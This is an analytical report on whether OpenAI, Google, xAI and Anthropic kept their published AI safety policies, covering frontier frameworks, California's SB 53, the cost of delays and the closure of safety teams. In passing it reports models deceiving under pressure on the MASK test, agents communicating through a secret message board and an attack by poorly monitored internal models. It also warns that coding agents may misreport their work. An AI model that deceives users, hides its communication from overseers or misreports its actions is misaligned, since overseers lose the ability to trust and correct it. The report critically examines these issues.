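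OpenAI admitted that the wording of its policy was "ambiguous" and promised to make it clearer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the policy was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This seems right to me whatever the policy originally meant, because when a company reinterprets a rule in the same document that announces the release, outsiders can't tell whether it is correcting unclear wording or excusing a violation.

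According to the system card, OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact. OpenAI acknowledged that this did not protect against harm in the way that an adequate Safeguards Report on internal use would require. It more or less conceded that it lacked the safeguards, so the dispute is about whether it needed them.

OpenAI's answer depends on treating two abilities differently. It couldn't rule out that the model was dangerous at hacking, so it assumed it was. But it assumed the model's long-range autonomy was safe, even though it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project points out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks on its own. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, it would probably have needed the extra safeguards even on its own reading of the policy.

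In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for internal use. The attack involved different models, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its policy in February. But it shows why the disputed safeguards matter, because the danger came from models that OpenAI was using internally and not monitoring closely enough.

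### The case against Google

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, its Gemini 3 setting for complex problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's policy calls for a new risk assessment when a new version of a model shows "a material increase in performance", but Google published none with the update.

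Gallagher is the only source for Google's replies. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied. Asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, described the model as the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the Deep Think update and claimed more than twice the reasoning performance of 3 Pro. The announcement is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's first reply. The most charitable explanation is that Google builds 3.1 Pro on 3 Pro and the spokesperson regarded them as versions of one model. But the policy also covers new versions, and doubled performance is surely a material increase.

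The second reply is more believable. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes a full evaluation that focused on Deep Think and found that the model hadn't reached any of the policy's dangerous levels. The evaluation covered five areas of risk, which would be a lot to do in a week, so Google had probably done much of the work before it updated Deep Think.

If so, Google may have kept its promise. The policy requires an assessment, but its section on disclosure doesn't commit Google to publishing the results. Google states only that it aims to inform governments if a model reaches a dangerous level and poses a serious risk that Google hasn't dealt with. For a week, people used a much stronger model with only Google's assurance that anyone had checked it.

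The old results were also a poor substitute in cybersecurity, because Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold, using up part of Google's safety margin. In the new tests, 3.1 Pro was better at hacking than 3 Pro but still below the dangerous level.

Google had been late with safety information before. In April, Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro still had no model card, in apparent violation of promises to the US government and international bodies. OpenAI had published the system card for Deep Research weeks after releasing it. People outside a company can't use a report published after a launch to object beforehand, though neither delay shows that a company skipped its tests.

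### The case against xAI

The complaint against xAI is the simplest because the company's policy sets a numerical limit. Under the policy of 20 August 2025, xAI would deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate on a test called MASK was below 50% (xAI, 2025). The test compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie, and measures how often the model contradicts what it appears to believe.

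xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), published six days later, reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI wrote that the result did not "pose serious concerns" because the company had designed the model for coding and didn't expect it to be widely used as a general assistant.

The sentence that sets the limit has no exception for coding models. According to the model card, people can also use Grok Code Fast 1 as a general-purpose chat model, which is one reason xAI ran most of the same tests on it as on Grok 4. A dishonest coding agent may well be worse than a dishonest chatbot, because it can change files and run programs, and its user often relies on the agent's own account of what it did.

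The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticises the limit, which is based on MASK, because MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model. If that is right, breaking the limit may have put few people in danger. But it is still a bad sign that xAI set aside its only numerical limit for this kind of risk within a week of publishing it.

Later xAI models did better, with dishonesty rates just under the 50% limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in its AI model catalogue, lists a rate of 47%, and Gallagher gives 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking. The limit may have pushed xAI to make its models more honest, or only to get them just under 50% on this test. Grok 4 Fast's rate rises to 63% when the user turns off its reasoning, which makes the second explanation a little more likely.

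### Grading the policies

Three disputes are too few to show how good the policies are in general. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 of the policies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy got 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject and 100% if it covered the subject as well as possible. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

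The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers chose a demanding standard, so the low scores are partly a result of comparing a young industry with much older ones. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%. At least one company has already made each of those promises, so the others can't easily claim they are impossible.

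The policies were especially weak at specifying how much risk is acceptable. Every company scored below 25% on this, often because its policy used words like "severe" without defining them measurably. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%.

Some promises had become weaker. xAI's draft policy contained specific limits on dangerous abilities, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for hacking. The final policy, published that August, left them out. A company can have good reasons to revise a limit, but Stelling and colleagues note that outsiders can't easily recognise those reasons if the company doesn't publish them.

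The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 AI Safety Index covers more than policy documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety testing, current harms and governance. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Score for safety policy (Stelling and colleagues) | Index grade for safety policy | Index overall grade |
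|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The two sets of policy grades rank the companies in almost the same order, but they aren't fully independent, which weakens the confirmation. The institute's own experts did the grading, but they used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for this area. The researchers disclose that SaferAI also helped write the policy of G42, an AI company that came third in SaferAI's study with 24%.

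The Index has critics. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its experts share its worries. The French company Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. The complaint is fair for some indicators, but Mistral also had no published safety policy to grade.

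Neither project measures how much harm was prevented. Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had promised, and warn that a company may do better or worse than its policy. In theory, a company could reach three times the median score by copying its rivals' best paragraphs, without running any more tests. The institute also looks at practices and known incidents, but it has to rely mostly on what companies report, and it acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture.

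OpenAI's case is a reason not to read too much into the grades. It came second overall in the Index and first for risk assessment, based on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. By then its staff had seen agents using the secret message board, and the attack on Hugging Face followed in July. xAI, which got an F, had the scandal over Grok's sexualised images. Companies with higher grades may still pose less risk on average, but nine companies are too few to show it.

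### What the law adds

Until recently, a company that broke its own safety policy risked little more than embarrassment. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety policy, and forbids them to mislead the public about whether they have done so. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act also requires companies to publish and follow a policy.

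The European Union specifies more of what a policy must contain. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to manage serious risks. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a policy that meets set criteria. A company still chooses many of its own limits and safeguards, but it can't leave out a whole subject as easily.

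These laws have already changed what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies, including xAI and Meta, published or expanded their safety policies as the American and European deadlines approached. xAI's June 2026 policy follows the EU code and covers hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation (xAI, 2026).

Enforcing the promises is harder. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear under SB 53 when a company has violated its own policy. This matters for GPT-5.3-Codex because a court would have to decide what OpenAI's policy meant, but OpenAI wrote the policy, calls it ambiguous and says it intended the more lenient reading. In February, California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny that the state was investigating.

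The fine is also small. Gallagher puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion, so a $1 million penalty would be like fining someone with $100,000 about 14 cents. A company might fear the publicity or a long court case more than the fine, and several violations would cost more than one. But no sensible company would delay an important model just to avoid the fine.

A more serious problem is that requiring companies to keep their promises gives them a reason to promise less. A promise to test "where appropriate" is almost impossible to break, so it carries less legal risk than a promise to run a specific test before every release. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. According to Gallagher, it is much less detailed than the Responsible Scaling Policy and sets out levels of risk without tying them to binding safeguards. The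 Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed the policy's pledge to pause.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves the same purpose, while Google has no separate document for regulators, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis that describes the separation as unnecessary. A company may innocently want two documents so that it can try ambitious safeguards without breaking the law each time one proves unworkable. Karnofsky similarly favors flexible policies, arguing that rigid promises can force a company to put its effort into the wrong safeguards. But if the law applies only to the less demanding document, it doesn't hold the company to the promises that are hardest to keep.

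The policy analyst Dean Ball argues that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to know which safeguards are best, so he sees the flexibility of SB 53 as a strength. Gallagher answers that someone other than the companies could write the standards. In American accounting, an expert nonprofit supervised by a federal regulator writes the rules that auditors check companies against. Nothing comparable exists for AI, so when a company's policy is vague, a regulator can do little more than check that the company has followed it.

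## Do safeguards survive when they become expensive?

A company can change a safety policy it wrote itself. Under SB 53, a developer must follow the policy it has published, but it may later publish a weaker one if it explains the change. Critics of self-regulation argue that companies will use this freedom to drop the safeguards they can't afford, because a company that spends far more on safety than its rivals will fall behind.

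Executives can sincerely care about safety and still conclude that a particular delay is too expensive this year. Safeguards can be useful even so, since many good ones are cheap. But if this argument is right, whether a safeguard lasts will depend more on its cost than on the danger it guards against.

The claim that companies drop safeguards that become too expensive is testable only if we can say beforehand roughly how much a company would pay to keep them. Otherwise, whenever a company keeps a costly safeguard, a critic can reply that it could evidently bear the cost.

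### The price of a six-week delay

Suppose a safety team asks for six more weeks before a release (all numbers are invented). The delay would cost the company $1.8 billion and cut the risk of a serious accident by 80%. The accident would cost the company $10 billion. If *p* is the chance of the accident without the delay, waiting prevents an average loss of 0.8 × *p* × $10 billion, which is more than $1.8 billion only if *p* is above 22.5%.

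Most of the damage would fall on other people, though. If the accident would cost society $100 billion in total, the delay is worthwhile for society whenever *p* is above 2.25%. Between 2.25% and 22.5%, a company that cares only about profit releases the model against the public interest. At 10%, for example, the delay would reduce society's expected loss by $8 billion but the company's by only $0.8 billion, less than half the cost of the delay.

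A cost of $300 million a week is plausible. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for those three months, or about $1.3 billion a week. A late model could easily reduce those sales by a quarter.

Liability, reputation and staff can all bring the company's figure closer to society's. In this table, each change adds to the ones above it.

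| What changes | Cost of the accident to the company | Net cost of the delay | Delay pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 billion | $1.8 billion | 22.5% |
| Courts make the company pay victims $15 billion more | $25 billion | $1.8 billion | 9% |
| Customers leave after the accident, costing another $10 billion | $35 billion | $1.8 billion | 6.4% |
| Staff would resign over a rushed launch, costing $600 million | $35 billion | $1.2 billion | 4.3% |

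Staff can resign over a rushed launch whether or not it causes an accident. That makes resignations harder for executives to ignore than lawsuits, which come only after an accident that an executive may bet won't happen. But staff who own shares also gain from a launch that goes well, which may make some of them slower to object.

Courts have few precedents for deciding who is liable for harm done by a general-purpose model. Anthropic has told investors that people could sue it over such harm and that its insurance might not be adequate, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company without enough insurance has more reason to be careful, but only up to the point where the damage would bankrupt it, because its owners lose no more money if the accident is even worse.

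Reputation works less well than the table suggests, because companies share it. Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any leading AI company could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on all of them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Some of the harm from a careless company's accident can therefore fall on its competitors, including careful ones.

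Competitors also make waiting more expensive. If one launches during the six weeks and permanently takes customers, the delay might cost the company $3.6 billion instead of $1.8 billion. The last figure in the table would then rise from 4.3% back to 10.7%. Society's figure would hardly change, because the competitor would gain most of what the company loses.

Even a company that cares about everyone, and not only about profit, might refuse to delay a release. If a model has a 5% chance of causing the accident and a delay cuts this by four percentage points, the reduction is worth $4 billion to society. But if the delay also lets a reckless rival take the lead, and that raises the chance of an equally bad accident by three points, the net benefit falls to $1 billion, which is less than the delay's $1.8 billion cost. This reasoning is valid but very convenient for the company, because the result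 depends on the three-point figure, which the company estimates itself and nobody can check.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the closest thing to a test of the argument. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, the company would have to stop and wait.

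Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. It divides safeguards into those Anthropic will maintain whatever its rivals do, and those it recommends for the whole industry without promising to adopt them alone. The ASL-3 filters are in the first group, while protection of a model's weights against theft by foreign governments has moved to the second. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, point out that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards that it could relax if competitors were lax, but now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

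Anthropic gave three reasons. Its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some safeguards planned for more powerful models were very hard, perhaps impossible, for one company to build. It cited the research organisation RAND, which says security good enough to stop the most capable governments is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

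All three stem from the worry about reckless rivals described in the last example. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others carried on, less responsible developers would set the pace and it would no longer be able to do useful safety research.

This fits the commercial-pressure argument well. In the same document, the same executives kept the safeguards that Anthropic says it had introduced "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company" and withdrew the promise to adopt the expensive ones. They expected models to become more dangerous, so a decrease in danger can't explain the withdrawal.

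Cost isn't the whole explanation, because a company can't buy security that nobody knows how to provide. But Anthropic's old policy covered that case by requiring the company to stop if it couldn't build a required safeguard. Anthropic gave up that promise, which was always the most expensive part of the policy to keep.

### Pressure on the risk assessment

The model above assumes that the company knows *p*, or at least estimates it honestly. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, describes how the cost of a safeguard can distort that estimate.

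Under the old policy, it would have been especially disruptive for Anthropic to find that a model could give serious help with the worst chemical or biological weapons, or that it could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic's leaders thought a model had a reasonable chance of reaching such levels within about two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the matching security ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting models so tightly that the effect would be much the same.

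So everyone working on the assessment knew that one answer could cripple the company. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result. But he was under that pressure himself, and people who talk themselves into a convenient conclusion usually believe they were being reasonable.

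Karnofsky's solution was to remove the penalty for reporting high risk. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports that are supposed to describe the danger as it is, and a finding of high risk no longer triggers a pause by itself. Staff should find it easier to report high risk honestly when doing so doesn't force a pause, but their findings also have weaker consequences. Anthropic could have kept the pause and let outsiders with no stake in the answer assess the risk, but Karnofsky regards outside review as both risky and untried, and Version 3.0 of the policy requires it only in narrow circumstances.

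He also thinks the pause was never the useful part of the policy. In his experience, staff did the work because it was a public goal that leadership backed, and missing it would have been embarrassing and might have counted against them in performance reviews. He wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain". This is close to accepting that a company will only keep safeguards that don't hurt its business too much, and looking for the most effective ones within that limit.

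Karnofsky went further and predicted that no leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Six months later, OpenAI slowed development of GPT-6 Astra because of its framework. The model still came out within a month, so whether the prediction failed depends on what counts as significant.

### Mixed verdicts and a broken promise

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but warmed to it as they studied it. They had always doubted that Anthropic would keep its pledge to pause, so losing the pledge mattered less to them than to readers who had believed it. They thought Anthropic could keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and later use its escape clause, or drop it and explain why. The escape clause would give Anthropic an incentive to argue that its own models added little danger. They preferred the third option, and they gave Anthropic credit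 for not lowering any of its existing safeguards and for reporting on models it uses only internally.

They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a clear pledge would have drawn attention from the public and perhaps from regulators. Anthropic won't cause the same alarm if it reports a high risk and then justifies the release. They also noted some fairly easy promises that Anthropic could have made and didn't, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing a model above a certain level of ability. It is hard to blame competition for leaving these out.

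Other critics accuse Anthropic of breaking its word, and thezvi collects the evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, once told a sceptic that the policy made the conditions for a pause "very clear", and accused him of not having read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. People took jobs at Anthropic, or defended those who did, partly because of such assurances.

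Anthropic correctly says in its defence that the policy always allowed revisions and always had an escape clause. But the clause in the second version applied only if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act. In February Anthropic replaced the policy before the clause could matter, rather than invoking it. Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the rules, but it also went back on something it had let people rely on.

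Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable, that Anthropic should never have published it, and that Anthropic was not wrong to drop the pledge. But he argues that a company that gains trust by making a promise should lose something when it withdraws that promise. thezvi agrees, and credits Anthropic with admitting the change openly and early instead of waiting until the pledge would have stopped a launch.

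The timing helps Anthropic's case in one respect. Karnofsky began arguing for the change in February 2025, and it took a year of internal effort, which is a long time in AI. A published pledge evidently makes a policy somewhat harder to change, even when the company is free to drop it. Changing the policy has since become easier. Anthropic revised it again in the spring to make explicit that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, and by 8 July had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

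### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI had made its own safeguards conditional on its rivals' behaviour ten months earlier. In April 2025, Fortune reported that the company's Preparedness Framework now allowed it to change its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protection. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took this as proof that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said the race to the bottom was speeding up.

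A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards to match a less careful competitor is easy to defend in a single case. If a dangerous ability is already available to everyone, one company's refusal to sell it protects nobody. But the clause becomes a problem when several companies have it. Suppose three careful companies may each relax their safeguards to match the least careful developer. A fourth company that never promised anything can then free all three from their promises, even if it is small, as long as its model is dangerous enough.

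OpenAI set conditions for relaxing a safeguard that would slow a race to the bottom. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall danger, and keep its own protection stronger than the rival's. If every company insisted on being somewhat safer than the least safe one, they wouldn't all end up with the weakest safeguards. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met these conditions, and it may know very little about a rival's safeguards. Karnofsky said Anthropic also struggles to find out how well its competitors protect their models, especially those still in training.

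Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also commits the company to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is more effective and the cost is comparable. This could spread good ideas quickly. But like the other measures discussed here, the commitment is limited by cost, so it doesn't require Anthropic to adopt a better safeguard that is much more expensive.

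### Refusing the Pentagon

Two days after Anthropic published Version 3.0, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop two restrictions on how a customer, the US Department of Defense, could use Claude. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The restrictions covered mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

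The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico. The contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, little more than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The label was a bigger threat because it could drive away every business that also sells to the military. The dispute lasted months. Anthropic told investors this autumn that its views on safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government purchasing.

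Amodei's refusal is good evidence that executives will sometimes keep a safeguard on principle even when it becomes expensive. He couldn't have known in February how much refusing would cost, but he kept to it after the threats had become specific.

Refusing also had advantages for Anthropic. Claude topped Apple's American chart of free apps within days, and giving in would have angered many of the people who build Anthropic's models. In the table's terms, staff and reputation both favoured refusal. Anthropic lost a customer and risked losing others, but it could go on training and selling its best models, which a long pause would have prevented.

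thezvi concludes that a stand a company takes now deserves more trust than a promise about a stand it will take later. This seems right, and it suggests a limit on what written policies can do. An executive facing a specific demand can see what he is refusing and who is watching. A pledge about some future model binds people who don't yet know what it will cost them.

The 2026 holds on models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview are similar evidence. They show that companies sometimes give up revenue for safety, but each lasted between a few days and a couple of months, much like the six-week delay in the model. No leading AI company has yet held back a finished, profitable model for a year while its rivals sold equivalents.

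### When rivals follow within months

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Anthropic's stand may have influenced the terms, since OpenAI said they included similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the military still got a leading AI model.

Withholding a model does much less good if someone else soon releases a similar one. Open-weight models are the clearest case, because nobody can restrict them after release. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and writer, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The research group Epoch AI found a longer gap for cybersecurity alone in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

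The two estimates measure different things, and the second is more relevant to holding back hacking abilities. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers could exploit 1,000 serious flaws and defenders repair 10% of the remaining ones each month. After three months 729 are left, and after six and a half months about 504. If defenders repair 30% a month instead, about 98 are left after six and a half months. A few months' head start can therefore prevent a lot of harm or rather little, depending on how many flaws defenders repair in that time.

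Holding back a model may also lengthen the gap, because developers of open-weight models can't train them on a stronger model's answers until its owner releases it. These gaps are also measured from models that are already public, so a rival has further to go to catch up with an unreleased one.

The common objection that "somebody else will build it anyway" is strong against holding back a release to prevent misuse, but fairly weak when the aim is to prevent accidents. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one model that will provide it, so the least careful supplier largely determines the danger. But when a company stops its own agents from breaking into other people's computers, it prevents those break-ins whatever its competitors do. Stopping its chatbot from flattering people in distress also helps, as long as most users don't switch to a rival's.

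A company that holds back a product can lose employees as well as customers. In January 2020, Google researchers described a chatbot called Meena, which the company didn't release to the public. The Wall Street Journal later reported that two of Meena's creators, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had pressed for a wider release and that executives had refused, at least once because the program didn't meet Google's safety and fairness standards. The two men left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened a chatbot service to the public in September 2022.

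In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into a harmful, sexualised relationship. She also sued Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology that August. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. No court decided whether the chatbots had caused her son's death.

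Google's caution delayed this kind of product by about two years but didn't keep it off the market. A young company with much less to lose released one instead. Character.AI's service was not the same product as Meena, though, and the founders might have left Google eventually for other reasons. Google may also have been protecting its reputation and search business as much as the public.

Google's own restraint ended soon afterwards. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Google opened Bard to the public less than four months later, despite objections from its staff. Chatbots hadn't become obviously safer in those months. Google had held back for nearly three years while it had little to lose by waiting, and it released a chatbot once waiting became a commercial risk. This case is the most direct support for the commercial-pressure argument.

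### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic has since taken on new obligations. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering at $83 a share. The company itself offered 956 million shares, enough to raise about $79 billion before fees.

The documents for the sale show how much a delay would hurt Anthropic financially. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after its first operating profit in the second, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. It has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with around $70 billion due within a year. At the end of September it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

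Anthropic can afford a six-week delay costing $1.8 billion, which is less than 1% of its cash and the proceeds of the share sale combined. If it refuses a delay of that length, it can't plausibly claim that it lacks the money.

A long pause would be harder to afford. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic takes in $68 billion a year, so the $70 billion due within a year would use up all of it and leave nothing for salaries. The full $895 billion is about 13 years' revenue at that rate. The contracts make sense only if the company keeps growing fast, and The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that most of its agreements for computing capacity are noncancelable. Two customers also bring in about a fifth of its revenue. If they are of equal size, losing one would cost about $1.7 billion a quarter, almost as much as the hypothetical delay.

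Anthropic's growth depends on new models. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes a draft of the prospectus in which Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published an essay urging the industry to pace itself. Anthropic would answer that it wants everyone to slow down together, and that stopping alone would achieve little. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing the same way and adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless AI takes over much of its research.

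Anthropic told investors that the return on its safety spending is unclear, and that safety competes with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power Anthropic devoted to AI research. The figure excludes the filters and monitors that run in Anthropic's products, and it is hard to tell whether 6% is a lot without comparable figures from other companies. Tracking the share for several years would still be useful, because a decline would be an early sign that Anthropic was putting other spending ahead of safety.

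Shareholders are usually the ones who punish a company for putting anything ahead of profit, and Anthropic has taken away most of their power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and a single share belonging to the seven founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most other questions. The company is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people it affects. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warned investors it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of that mission, even at the expense of near-term shareholder value.

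That warning partly protects Anthropic against lawsuits from disappointed shareholders and makes it easier for executives to accept a costly delay, but it doesn't require them to accept one. Directors with a duty to balance interests can still release almost any model, as long as they have weighed the danger.

So a great deal depends on the founders. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave each of them about $4 billion and a weaker personal reason to maximize profit. They keep control of the votes even after giving the shares away. If they decided to hold back a model for a year because it was too dangerous to sell, ordinary shareholders couldn't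 outvote them, but Amazon, Google and the other suppliers would still expect to be paid.

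## What happens to safety teams and to staff who object?

Founders who have voting control of a company still depend on employees to tell them when a model is dangerous. AI companies have repeatedly closed the teams they set up to do this, and some employees who objected have resigned or lost their jobs.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team and gave themselves four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date".

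OpenAI's promise of 20% was much smaller than it sounds because it applied only to computing the company had already secured in 2023. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this was enough for 100 units of work a year, and that OpenAI's capacity then doubled every year. Over four years the company would do 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units of work. If the team got 20 units a year, its total of 80 would be about 5% of the company's computing. If the promise meant 20 units spread over all four years, the share would be 1.3%.

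The team apparently didn't get even the smaller amount it expected. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that its allocation never came close to 20%. Nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. OpenAI has never published a figure that would confirm or refute the report.

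Sutskever and Leike both left that month. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products", as quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024). His complaint about computing power is more credible because he gave up a senior job over it and Fortune's sources described the same shortage. The complaint alone wouldn't prove much, since the head of almost any research team would like more computing power.

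OpenAI then closed the team, less than a year into its four-year project. It said it was integrating the members into other research groups, and it put co-founder John Schulman in charge of alignment research. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do.

### Other closures

OpenAI closed two more teams over the next two years. AGI Readiness advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024 and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready. He added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. Mission Alignment, which promoted the company's mission to staff and the public, lasted from September 2024 to February 2026.

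| Team | Closed | What the company did with the work or staff |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | March 2023 | Kept a separate Office of Responsible AI |
| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | Moved most members to its generative AI group |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | May 2024 | Spread members across its research groups |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Moved members to other teams |
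| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | February 2026 | Moved members to other teams and made the leader "chief futurist" |

The Microsoft case has the clearest evidence of commercial pressure. The newsletter Platformer reported that the team had about 30 members in 2020 and that Microsoft cut it to seven in October 2022. In a recorded meeting about that cut, a vice president told the team that the chief executive and the chief technology officer were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and closed the rest of the team in March. Microsoft replied that it had increased its overall spending on responsible AI.

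### Did the work move or shrink?

When companies close a safety team, they usually say its work continues elsewhere, and there are good reasons to spread safety work across other teams. A separate safety team can spend years writing papers that no engineer uses, and some safeguards need people from many departments, as Anthropic's biology filters did. But a safety researcher who joins a product group may get a manager whose own success depends on launching the product.

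Suppose a company breaks up a safety team of 20. If it has really moved the work, most of the team should still be working on safety at the company a year later. They should have kept their computing budget, and their tests should still be run before each release. They should also be able to reach whoever approves the release as easily as before. If half of them have left and the others now work on making the product faster, the safety work has shrunk, even if the organisation chart assigns it to other teams.

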